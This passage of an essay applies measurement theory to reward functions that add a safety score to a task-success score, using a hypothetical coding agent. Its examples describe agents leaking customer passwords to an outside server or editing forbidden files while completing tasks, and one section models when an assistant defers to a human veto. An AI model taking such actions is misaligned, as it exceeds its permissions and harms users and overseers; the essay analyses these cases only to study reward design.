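# When Safety and Task Objectives Can Be Measured on One Reward Scale

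## What does it mean to measure safety and task success on one scale?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for each step. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Designers who want an agent to be both useful and safe often define the reward as one score for getting the task done plus another for staying within the rules. Adding these scores treats safety and task success as amounts of the same quantity. Whether they are is a question for representational measurement theory, which studies when comparisons can be turned into numbers and what those numbers mean.

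An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each situation, the next action or the odds of each possible action. Over a run of T steps the agent collects rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, and their sum is the return. The environment and the policy may both involve chance, so one policy gives different returns on different runs, and training aims at the average:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here π is the policy and E is the average over possible runs, weighted by their probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the decision-theory rule of picking the option with the best average value. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) equates the return of a run with its utility, and J with the expected utility.

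Researchers already train models on totals of this kind. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small code-writing model on 0.6 times a score for working code plus 0.4 times a score for secure code, choosing the weights to favour working code slightly. The security score came from Bandit, a program that scans Python for risky constructs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents on a safety-alignment score from 0 to 3, plus a score from 0 to 2 for well-formed output, minus a penalty for length. Perfect formatting can therefore make up for the loss of two of the three alignment points. Even if a reward is only a training signal and has nothing to measure, anyone who defends 0.6 as the right weight is making a claim about how much safety is worth in units of task success, and that claim needs support.

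### Nine outcomes

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a repository with a bug in it, a set of tests, and rules about what not to change. Each run ends at one of three safety levels: s0 (a serious violation, such as copying customer passwords to an outside server), s1 (a minor breach, such as editing a file it was told not to touch), or s2 (no violation). Each run also ends at one of three task levels: t0 (failed), t1 (partially complete), or t2 (complete). An outcome is a pair (s, t), so there are nine possible outcomes.

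The task levels are close to what real systems use. In the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a coding agent gets the full task score only if its patch passes every test, including the tests that exposed the bug and those that passed before the patch. Failed runs earn partial credit for passing some of the tests and for finding the relevant files. The reward also penalizes problems such as garbled text and faulty tool calls. The example adds a safety term, which this reward lacks.

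The designer starts with preferences over the nine outcomes. For each of the 36 pairs, either one outcome is better or the two are equally good. The designer assigns numbers to the outcomes only afterwards, if at all.

### How rods get their lengths

Length can be measured on one scale without difficulty. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side with one end flush and seeing which sticks out. If these comparisons are consistent, we can number the rods so that longer rods get larger numbers, but many different numberings would do this. We can narrow them down by laying rods end to end and requiring the number for the joined rod to equal the sum of the numbers for its parts.

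Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (the letters stand for multiple criteria decision making), work through a case with five rods, r1 the shortest and r5 the longest. Space allows only a few joins. The observed order, from longest to shortest, is r1+r5, r3+r4, r1+r2, r5, r4, r3, r2, r1. They try three numberings:

| Numbering | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r1+r5 | r3+r4 | r1+r2 |
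|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 41 | 29 |
| B | 10 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 100 | 110 | 185 | 101 |
| C | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 29 | 43 | 35 | 30 |

All three numberings get the single rods right. B fails on the joined rods because it puts r3+r4 far above r1+r5. A and C reproduce every observation but differ on an untested comparison, r2+r3 against r1+r4. A assigns 35 to both, while C assigns 33 to r2+r3 and 32 to r1+r4. So fitting all the data doesn't make a numbering useful for prediction.

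We can solve this problem with identical copies of one standard rod. If rod r is longer than seven copies laid end to end but shorter than eight, its length is between 7 and 8. Laying two copies of r end to end and comparing them with a row of standard rods halves the uncertainty, and using four copies of r cuts it to a quarter. As we keep doubling the copies of r, the range narrows to a single number.

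The general result goes back to Helmholtz in 1887 and Hölder in 1901. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, set it out in two parts. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as long as y" and x∘y for the two rods end to end. A representation theorem gives conditions under which some function φ assigns each rod a positive number such that

x ≽ y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and φ(x∘y) = φ(x) + φ(y).

For rods, the conditions are these:

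- The comparisons form a weak order: they cover every pair, allow ties and contain no cycles.
- Replacing a part by a longer one never makes the whole shorter.
- The grouping of three or more rods makes no difference.
- Joining two rods gives something longer than either.
- If x is longer than y, some rod z is short enough that y∘z is no longer than x.
- Enough copies of any rod, however short, outrun any other rod.

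All but the fifth must hold for an additive numbering to exist. The fifth ensures that the set of rods is rich enough for the proof.

A uniqueness theorem then describes how much choice of scale remains. For rods, any two functions that satisfy both requirements differ only by a positive factor, like the one that converts inches to centimetres.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat existence and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of measurement. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes insist that whether a scale of a given type exists is a mathematical question, regardless of what the experimenter wants. Likewise, in reward design, once the 36 comparisons are settled, they determine whether a safety score plus a task score can reproduce them.

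### Scale types, and what happens when labels are added

The uniqueness theorem also determines which conclusions we can draw from the numbers. If one rod is twice as long as another, that holds in any unit, so it is a fact about the rods. But the claim that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as one at 30 becomes false in Fahrenheit. A scale's type is the set of changes to its numbers that leave the representation valid. The usual names for these types come from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The examples below are from *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

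| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Order |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Celsius temperature | Order, and comparisons of differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length, mass, Kelvin temperature | All of these, and ratios |

Narens and Luce caution that nobody has worked out exactly when staying true under permitted changes is enough to make a statement meaningful. The test is still good enough here as a warning sign, because a ranking that flips under a permitted change of labels came from the labels.

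If the designer of the coding agent knows only that s2 beats s1, which beats s0, and that t2 beats t1, which beats t0, then both scores are ordinal. The task levels can be labeled 0, 1 and 3, and the safety levels 0, 1 and 2. Each cell gives the sum of the task and safety labels, first with a clean run (s2) labeled 2, then with it labeled 4.

| | t0 failed | t1 partial | t2 complete |
|---|---|---|---|
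| s0 serious violation | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| s1 minor breach | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| s2 clean | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 |

Both sets of labels put the safety levels in the same order, but they rank the two agents differently. With the first labels, the agent that leaks the passwords and fixes the bug scores 3, while the agent that acts safely but fixes nothing scores 2. With the second labels, the leaking agent still scores 3, but the safe agent scores 4 and ranks higher.

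Sijwali and Saha's reward has the same weakness. Their score for working code goes up in stages: 0 for a program Python cannot parse, 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and the rest for passing tests. A program that does not parse but raises no security finding gets a total of 0.4. This is higher than the total for a program that runs and prints something but passes no test and has the worst possible security score, which gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the printing stage were raised from 0.6 to 0.7, the stages would stay in the same order, but the insecure program would score higher, with 0.42. Their pilot evaluation, with 20 prompts per model, could not have exposed this because no program raised a security finding, so the security score was always 1.0.

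Better scales for each score separately would help only partly. Suppose both scores are interval scales, so that differences within safety are meaningful and so are differences within task success. The designer can still multiply the task score by ten and leave the safety score alone, just as one can switch from metres to centimetres without changing kilograms, and the ranking of the totals can change again. Adding the scores requires a common unit, which means that some increase in safety must be worth exactly as much to the designer as some increase in task success. Choosing weights such as 0.6 and 0.4 assumes an exchange rate of this kind without deriving it from any comparison.

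Some researchers have worked on the spacing problem in reward models, which are functions trained on comparisons or ratings to give each output a number. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) starts from judgements of how strongly one response beats another, and learns the thresholds between degrees of preference from data instead of setting them by hand. *WildReward* (2026) sorts user feedback into four grades, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and trains without assuming equal gaps between them. But its final score is the expected value of the predicted feedback, which treats the gaps as equal because the grades are labelled 1 to 4. A response with an even chance of getting 1 or 4 therefore scores 2.5, the same as one with an even chance of getting 2 or 3.

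### Three places where a sum enters

Write f(s) for the safety score and g(t) for the task score, and suppose the agent receives both at every step k. The quantity it maximises is then

J(π) = E[ Σₖ ( f(sₖ) + g(tₖ) ) ].

This formula adds things up in three different ways, and each needs its own defence.

A designer who adds the scores for safety and task success within a step is treating the move from a minor breach to no breach as worth the same whether the task failed or succeeded.

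The Σ runs over time, which commits the designer to valuing a run as the sum of its pieces. This can fail even for everyday goods. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No additive score can fit these preferences, because if three pairs of trousers score higher than three jackets, six pairs of trousers must score higher than three of each. Similarly, a designer might forgive one minor breach but see a second in the same run as a pattern, and judge the two together to be far more than twice as bad as one.

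The expectation E averages reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Compare a policy that always reaches t1 with one that has an even chance of reaching t0 or t2. If the labels for t0, t1 and t2 are 0, 1 and 3, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5 compared with 1. If the labels are 0, 2 and 3, the gamble still averages 1.5, but the certain outcome is worth 2. Both sets of labels rank the task levels in the same order, so the designer has to choose the spacing between them to reflect how much risk is acceptable.

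Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the same additive form can apply to several criteria, several possible states of the world or several moments in time. The mathematics is the same in each case, but it constrains different preferences, so someone may satisfy the conditions for one case and violate those for another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, given four assumptions about interpretation, five axioms on preferences are necessary and sufficient for a goal to be equivalent to maximising the expected sum of a reward that depends only on the current step. This result covers adding rewards over time and averaging over possible outcomes, but it doesn't establish whether the reward for a single step splits into a safety part and a task part.

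### One number need not be a sum

Any weak order on the nine outcomes can be turned into single scores by giving the worst outcome 1, the next 2, and so on, with ties sharing a number. Requiring the scores to have the form f(s) + g(t) is a much stronger condition.

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 shows the gap. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a safety score between 0 and 1 by a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, so that a severe violation earns nothing however helpful the answer. Their helpfulness score also credits a constructive refusal, which makes it a little different from task success, but the arithmetic carries over. Score both sets of levels in the coding example 0, ½, 1 and multiply:

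| | t0 failed | t1 partial | t2 complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 serious violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 minor breach | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| s2 clean | 0 | ½ | 1 |

No sum of the form f(s) + g(t) can produce this ranking. The top row is a three-way tie, so f(s0) + g(t0) = f(s0) + g(t2), which means g(t0) = g(t2). The sum would then also tie (s2, t0) and (s2, t2), but their values under the product are 0 and 1.

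The zeros cause the problem here more than the multiplication does. If every score were above zero, taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum that ranks outcomes the same way, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that a ranking alone cannot distinguish the two forms. But when outcomes are uncertain and options are compared by their average scores, the product and the sum can rank those options differently, because the average of a logarithm is not generally the logarithm of the average.

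### Measuring without laying things end to end

No operation combines a clean run and a minor breach into a third level of safety, the way laying two rods end to end gives a third length. Narens and Luce recount that in 1940 the majority of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because psychology lacked such an operation. Conjoint measurement answered this objection in the 1960s by using trade-offs between two attributes instead. Debreu (1960) proved that suitable preferences over pairs have an additive representation, using a mix of algebraic and topological assumptions. Luce and Tukey (1964) derived an additive representation from weaker, purely algebraic assumptions. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, gave a version that still works when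 some levels of one attribute have no exact match on the other.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds that evaluators of AI systems rarely engage with the theory, and proposes it as one foundation for comparing those systems. To apply it to the coding agent, an evaluator would find the gain in task success that exactly offsets the drop from a clean run to a minor breach, then use that drop as a fixed unit to mark off equal steps along the task scale.

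## Which ordering conditions must the preferences meet first?

An evaluator can look for the gain in task success that offsets a minor breach only if she can rank the outcomes consistently. For a sum f(s) + g(t) to reproduce her ranking, the ranking must be complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). It must also satisfy preferential independence, which means that the task levels rank the same way at every safety level, and the safety levels rank the same way at every task level. Any ranking by sums has all these properties, so if her preferences lack one, no choice of labels or weights will make a sum fit.

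### Completeness

Write a ≽ b for "outcome a is at least as good as outcome b". Completeness requires, for all outcomes a and b, that

a ≽ b or b ≽ a, with both holding in a tie.

Any single real-valued score V(a), additive or not, ranks every pair of options, because one of any two real numbers is at least as large as the other.

In 27 of the 36 pairs of outcomes in the coding example, one outcome is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. The other nine pairs are harder to judge because they trade safety against task success. One such pair is a clean run that fixes nothing, (s2, t0), and a run that fixes the bug but edits a forbidden file, (s1, t2). An evaluator may find neither of them better and still refuse to call them equal.

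A small improvement to one run can test whether the two are tied. Suppose the clean run also leaves an accurate note about where the bug is. In a weak order, anything better than one of two equals is better than the other, so if the original runs were tied, the improved run would be better than the risky success. If she still cannot choose, the original runs were not tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this argument to the 1950s and collects the replies. Perhaps the evaluator lacks information and would rank the two runs if she knew more. Perhaps "at least as good as" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is indeterminate whether one run is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Or the runs may stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". If they are on a par, the evaluator has no complete ranking to report, whereas if she merely lacks information,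 she has one but cannot report it.

Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which many writers conflate. Two items are incommensurable if no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. They are incomparable if no relation such as better, worse or equally good holds between them with respect to whatever matters in the comparison. Incomparable items are always incommensurable, because a shared unit would allow a comparison, but incommensurable items may still be comparable. Justice and mercy plausibly share no unit, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Chang's *Introduction* to an earlier collection treats it as a platitude of measurement theory that items can be compared without a shared unit. For example,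 one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

If any of the coding agent's outcomes are incomparable, no single score can rank them all. If they are only incommensurable, they lack a common unit, but a designer could still rank all nine without being able to say how many fixed bugs a clean run is worth. Chang also insists that items can be compared only in some respect. The question "Which run is better?" is incomplete until the designer adds a purpose, such as "for deciding whether to deploy this agent", and adding one may remove some of the apparent incomparability.

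Ordinary numerical rewards can only represent one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. According to *The Parity Model*, an Oxford Faculty of Law page on Chang's work with AI, most current systems are built on the assumption that these are the only possible relations. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify the cases where this assumption fails.

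Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when someone has to pick a side anyway. Their person has two utility functions in mind, which could be safety and task success, and cannot compare x with y when each does better on one. If she must choose, she takes a weighted average, with weight w on safety and 1 − w on task success, but she cannot hold w steady. It varies from choice to choice around a mean m, with variance of about m(1 − m)/n, so a large n means small variations. Let Δ₁ be x's advantage over y in safety, Δ₂ its advantage in task success, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

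P(she picks x) ≈ Φ( [mΔ₁ + (1 − m)Δ₂] / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ), where τ = √(m(1 − m)/n).

Suppose the clean failure scores one unit higher than the risky success on safety and one unit lower on task success, with m = 0.55 and n = 100. She picks the clean failure about 84% of the time. If one run scores a unit higher on both, she always picks it, because it wins under every weight. She is fully rational by the paper's standard, but a learner that assumes a single utility function would interpret her choices as error-prone, with more errors where safety and task success conflict.

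Whether a person may call two options incomparable affects whether an AI assistant accepts her supervision. In the model, the assistant can carry out its proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person and let her veto it. If the assistant is certain of her utility and her choices contain errors, deferring is never optimal, because her errors can only make the outcome worse. If she is rational and may answer "incomparable", no other action does better than deferring on both utilities. That guarantee is weaker than showing that deferring is best, and the proof assumes that she keeps the status quo unless the proposal is clearly better.

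Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start, because annotators usually have to state a preference. Some protocols allow other answers. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could mark two responses as tied or choose "both bad / cannot judge", although the second label doesn't separate incomparable responses from wrong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could answer "about the same" but could not decline a comparison. Across 75 repeated comparisons, they preferred the same response both times in 68%. The rate was 58.6% when the first answer had been "slightly better" and 73.9% when it had been "much better". Near-ties could explain the unstable slight preferences, but they explain the unstable strong ones less well. Some of those might come from forced choices between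 incomparable responses, changes of mind or inattention.

The designer can reply that the agent has to act, so he can complete the ranking by deciding the missing comparisons himself. The nine trade-offs are then a policy the company has adopted, and he should defend them as policy, not as measurements of preferences anyone already had.

### Transitivity

Transitivity requires that a ≽ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≽ c. Numbers obey this rule, so any preference with a score must obey it too. Someone with sensible priorities can break it if the attribute that decides changes from pair to pair. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave a three-option example about job applicants, which carries over to three runs of a coding agent with finer scores than s0 to s2:

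| Run | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The evaluator cares much more about safety than about task success, but she knows that her safety scanner is accurate only to about one point. She therefore chooses the safer run when two runs differ by more than one point on safety, and otherwise the one with the higher task score. Suppose run y is one point safer than x, and z is one point safer than y, but x has the highest task score and z the lowest. She prefers x to y and y to z because of their task scores, but she prefers z to x because z is two points safer. A score V that matched these preferences would need V(x) > V(y) > V(z) > V(x), which is impossible.

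Tversky then tried to produce such cycles in the laboratory. He built five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so small differences were hard to see. He picked the eight students who seemed prone to cycles in a first session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, and had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%. Six of the eight had some cycle in their majority choices, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. Because Tversky had selected these students, the result does not show how common cycles are. In a separate group of 36 people, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only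 six did when he widened the gaps between the probabilities.

Early replications supported him, according to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), but more recent research has cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals. This dispute is about people, whereas a program that grades runs by the threshold rule will produce the cycle above every time.

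Majority voting among criteria can also create cycles. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives the example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability, where the better option wins on two of the three. With only a safety score and a task score, any real trade-off would end in a one-to-one tie. But suppose the designer splits safety into data handling and file permissions, and scores three runs on data, files and task success as (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The first run beats the second on two counts, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models by majority vote across measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found widespread cycles when it combined accuracy and efficiency measures, including one among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-14b.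 Cycles can also arise from pooling the preferences of many evaluators, even if each evaluator is consistent.

Complete preferences can be checked for cycles by examining every set of three options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that a complete relation contains a cycle exactly when it is intransitive, and that it is transitive exactly when it is transitive on every set of three options. Nine outcomes require checking 84 such sets.

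People usually treat a cycle as an error to correct, and Tversky's students would have agreed. When he explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their own choices had been transitive. The evaluator with the noisy scanner could average several scans of each run, or drop the one-point threshold. Dropping the threshold makes her ranking transitive, but scanner noise then determines some of her comparisons, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

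### From a weak order to a score

A complete and transitive ranking is a weak order, and the designer can score a finite one by numbering the outcomes from worst to best. As Bouyssou and Pirlot note, a score also exists when the set of outcomes is countably infinite, meaning that someone could list its members as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For each outcome a, let

V(a) = the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every k for which a ≽ aₖ.

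If a ≽ b, transitivity ensures that a is at least as good as every outcome that b is at least as good as, so V(a) includes every term in V(b). If a is strictly better than b, V(a) also includes the term for a itself, which V(b) lacks. Completeness ensures that any two outcomes can be compared, so the numbers rank all the outcomes in the same order as the preferences do.

When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many possible scores, and a weak order needs one more condition before real numbers can represent it. There must be a countable set of reference outcomes such that whenever a is strictly better than b, some reference outcome d satisfies a ≽ d ≽ b. Without this condition, no assignment of real numbers to outcomes can preserve the ranking. A lexicographic preference that puts safety first and uses task success only to break ties fails the condition when both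 attributes vary continuously.

### Preferential independence

A score for each outcome need not split into one part for safety and one for the task. For all safety levels s and s′ and all task levels t and t′, preferential independence requires:

- if (s, t) ≽ (s, t′), then (s′, t) ≽ (s′, t′);
- if (s, t) ≽ (s′, t), then (s, t′) ≽ (s′, t′).

The additive form implies this condition. If f(s) + g(t) ≥ f(s) + g(t′), cancelling f(s) leaves g(t) ≥ g(t′), and adding f(s′) to both sides gives the same ranking at the other safety level. The second line follows in the same way by cancelling g(t). The 27 easy verdicts in the coding example already relied on this condition, because "better on both attributes" means little if what counts as better on one depends on the other.

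Bouyssou and Pirlot's everyday counterexample is a gourmet who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. In a safety version, answers differ in the kind of request (benign or harmful) and the level of detail (vague or detailed). The detailed answer is better for a benign request, which requires g(detailed) > g(vague), but the vague answer is better for a request to help with a break-in, which requires g(vague) > g(detailed). No function g can satisfy both inequalities, even though the preference is still a weak order and someone could easily rank the four answers.

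A gate breaks preferential independence in a milder way, by making one attribute irrelevant at some level of the other. The reward in OpenAI's safe-completion training is safety multiplied by helpfulness, so an answer with a severe violation gets the same reward however helpful it is. Preferential independence would then require helpfulness to make no difference among safe answers either. When evaluating the trained models, Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over answers that graders had marked safe, so unsafe answers did not affect the helpfulness figure.

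A product F(s) × G(t) can tie the task levels or reverse their ranking, depending on the signs of its factors. Neither happens when both factors are always positive, because taking logarithms turns the product into the sum log F(s) + log G(t). If F(s0) = 0, every task level ties at s0, so the product acts as a gate. If F(s0) is negative, multiplying by it reverses the ranking of the task levels. Suppose a serious violation scores −1 and a clean run 1, while a partial task scores ½ and a complete one 1. Clean runs then get ½ and 1, while violating runs get −½ and −1, so completing the task lowers a violating run's score. The designer may want this reversal for an agent that is writing malware, but no sum of a safety term and a task term can express it.

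A designer could keep every factor positive by replacing each zero with 0.01. This restores an additive scale for the ranking, but the agent then gets a slightly higher reward for leaking the passwords and finishing the job than for leaking them and stopping.

With two attributes, preferential independence requires only that the ranking of each attribute's levels not depend on the level of the other. With a third attribute, such as cost, Bouyssou and Pirlot note that checking single attributes is not enough, because combinations of safety and task levels must also keep their ranking whatever the cost. Even with two attributes, a weak order can satisfy preferential independence and still have no additive scale, because it may violate double cancellation, a condition that involves three levels of each attribute.

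### Redescribing the attributes

According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors hold that failures of preferential independence almost always come from badly chosen attributes. Someone who wants pizza today and steak tomorrow, but not pizza twice, has a taste for variety, and the model should include variety as an attribute. The same move works for the harmful request. Replace the kind of request with the harm that the answer does, and let harm grow with detail when the request is harmful:

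| Answer | Detail | Harm | Detail minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign request, vague answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign request, detailed answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful request, vague answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, detailed answer | 2 | 4 | −2 |

More detail is now better at any fixed level of harm, and less harm is better at any fixed level of detail. A sum reproduces the intended ranking.

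OpenAI made a similar change to its safety policy. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user was asking for help with it. The revised policy depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so it allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a targeted, actionable guide. Using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on the safety of its outputs was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on malicious ones. This is some evidence for describing harm by the output, but not for a summed reward, since the reward was a product and kept its gate for severe violations.

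After redescription, the harm score still depends on the request. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the model refuses a user who announces an intention to blow up a building, even if the user asks only for general information that it could give someone else. So whoever scores harm has to consider the answer's wording, its level of detail and the user's stated intent together. Redescription moves the difficult judgement from the weights to the harm score, where it is harder to inspect.

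The new attributes are also harder to vary independently. To estimate the exchange rate between detail and harm, a designer would want to compare detailed answers to a harmful request at several levels of harm, including none. If harm rises with detail by definition, some of those combinations cannot occur, and the designer has fewer comparisons to work from.

The reply also stops being a claim about preferences if the designer can redefine attributes without limit. In the gate example, the designer could replace "task success" with "task success that counts after the safety check", set this new attribute equal to the whole product F(s) × G(t), score safety as zero everywhere, and call the result a sum. Any weak order with a numerical score can be written as a sum this way. Preferential independence is therefore informative only if the designer decides what the attributes are, and how to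 score them, before seeing which comparisons they must explain.

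## When does the ranking split into a safety score plus a task score?

Preferential independence orders the levels of each attribute. An additive scale must also assign a size to each step between levels, and the designer's trade-offs determine which steps are larger. If she prefers (s0, t1) to (s1, t0), any additive scale must make the task step from t0 to t1 larger than the safety step from s0 to s1. These comparisons of step size can contradict one another even when the ranking has no cycles.

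The table below ranks the coding agent's nine outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | t0 failed | t1 partial | t2 complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 serious violation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| s1 minor breach | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| s2 clean | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds. But three of the trade-offs cannot all fit a sum:

- (s0, t1) beats (s1, t0), so g(t1) − g(t0) > f(s1) − f(s0).
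- (s1, t2) beats (s2, t1), so g(t2) − g(t1) > f(s2) − f(s1).
- (s2, t0) beats (s0, t2), so f(s2) − f(s0) > g(t2) − g(t0).

Adding the first two inequalities gives g(t2) − g(t0) > f(s2) − f(s0), which contradicts the third, so no choice of f and g reproduces this ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the same ranking, with letters for the levels, to show that preferential independence is not enough.

In the table, the designer accepts one step less safety for one step more task success at both the bottom and the top of the scale, but she won't give up two steps of safety for two steps of task success. Someone who sees small compromises as normal engineering and large ones as a breach of trust could easily rank the runs this way.

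Double cancellation rules out such cases. For all safety levels a, b, c and task levels x, y, z, it requires:

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

Any additive scale satisfies it. The two premises become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)
f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

Adding the inequalities puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion. The rank table violates the condition with a, b, c = s0, s1, s2 and x, y, z = t0, t1, t2.

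Bouyssou and Pirlot use algebra, while Luce and Suppes use a graph. Applied here, the graph plots the value of a run against task success, with one curve for each safety level. Preferential independence means that the curves never cross. An additive scale also requires that some stretching and squeezing of the axes turn the curves into parallel straight lines, which isn't possible for every set of non-crossing curves.

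### Two safety levels are never a problem

With only two safety levels and a finite number of task levels, a weak order that satisfies preferential independence always has an additive scale. If s0 and s1 are equally good, f can be constant. Otherwise set f(s0) = 0 and f(s1) = 1. Each comparison then puts a limit on the difference between two task scores:

- (s0, t) ≽ (s0, t′), or the same comparison at s1, requires g(t′) − g(t) ≤ 0.
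- (s1, t) ≽ (s0, t′) requires g(t′) − g(t) ≤ 1.
- (s0, t) ≽ (s1, t′) requires g(t′) − g(t) ≤ −1.

A strict preference changes ≤ to <. Systems of this kind have a solution unless some of the inequalities form an impossible loop. A loop goes from one task level through others back to the start, so its left-hand sides add up to zero. The loop is impossible if its right-hand sides add up to less than zero, or to exactly zero with at least one strict inequality.

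An impossible loop would contain at least as many −1s as +1s. Transitivity merges an adjacent +1 and −1 into a 0. For example, (s1, t) ≽ (s0, t′) ≽ (s1, t″) gives (s1, t) ≽ (s1, t″). Any 0s between them don't prevent this, because preferential independence lets those comparisons hold at either safety level. Repeated merging therefore removes every +1. If a −1 remains, some outcome (s0, t) is at least as good as (s1, t′), which is strictly better than (s0, t′), and following the rest of the loop back to (s0, t) makes it strictly better than itself. If only 0s remain, at least one is strict, so some task level is strictly better than itself. A weak order allows neither, so the loop cannot exist.

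In *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) prove the result for rankings without ties by adding one column at a time. They came to the question while estimating the distribution of a quantity observed only with independent noise added.

Swapping the attributes gives the same result for two task levels, so the smallest case that can violate double cancellation has three levels of each attribute. An evaluator who grades tasks only as pass or fail will never see a violation, however finely she grades safety. Her preferences might still violate double cancellation once she recognises partial success.

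### Six rankings out of forty-two

Consider every ranking of the nine outcomes that has no ties, puts the levels in their usual order and satisfies preferential independence. A standard counting formula for such tables gives

9! × (0! × 1! × 2!) / (3! × 4! × 5!) = 42.

The violations are few enough to list by hand. In the pattern of the rank table, (s0, t1) beats (s1, t0), (s2, t0) beats (s0, t2), and (s1, t2) beats (s2, t1). Together with preferential independence, these three judgements force most of the order. From worst to best it runs

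(s0,t0), (s1,t0), (s0,t1), (s0,t2), (s2,t0), (s2,t1), (s1,t2), (s2,t2).

Only (s1, t1) is missing. It has to come above (s0, t1) and below (s2, t1), which leaves three places for it:

| Place of (s1, t1) | Ranks for s0 | Ranks for s1 | Ranks for s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above (s0, t1) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 8 | 6, 7, 9 |
| Between (s0, t2) and (s2, t0) | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 8 | 6, 7, 9 |
| Just below (s2, t1) | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 9 |

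Swapping the roles of safety and task success reverses all three judgements and gives three more rankings, making six in total. Mallows and Vanderbei reach the same count, and their example is the rank table with its rows and columns swapped. The other 36 rankings all have additive scales, so none can violate double cancellation.

A three-by-three table is therefore a lenient test. A ranking drawn at random from the 42 would pass it 86% of the time.

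### More levels, longer contradictions

Give the task a fourth level, t3, for a bug that the agent has both fixed and documented. Double cancellation is still necessary for an additive scale, but it is no longer sufficient:

| | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
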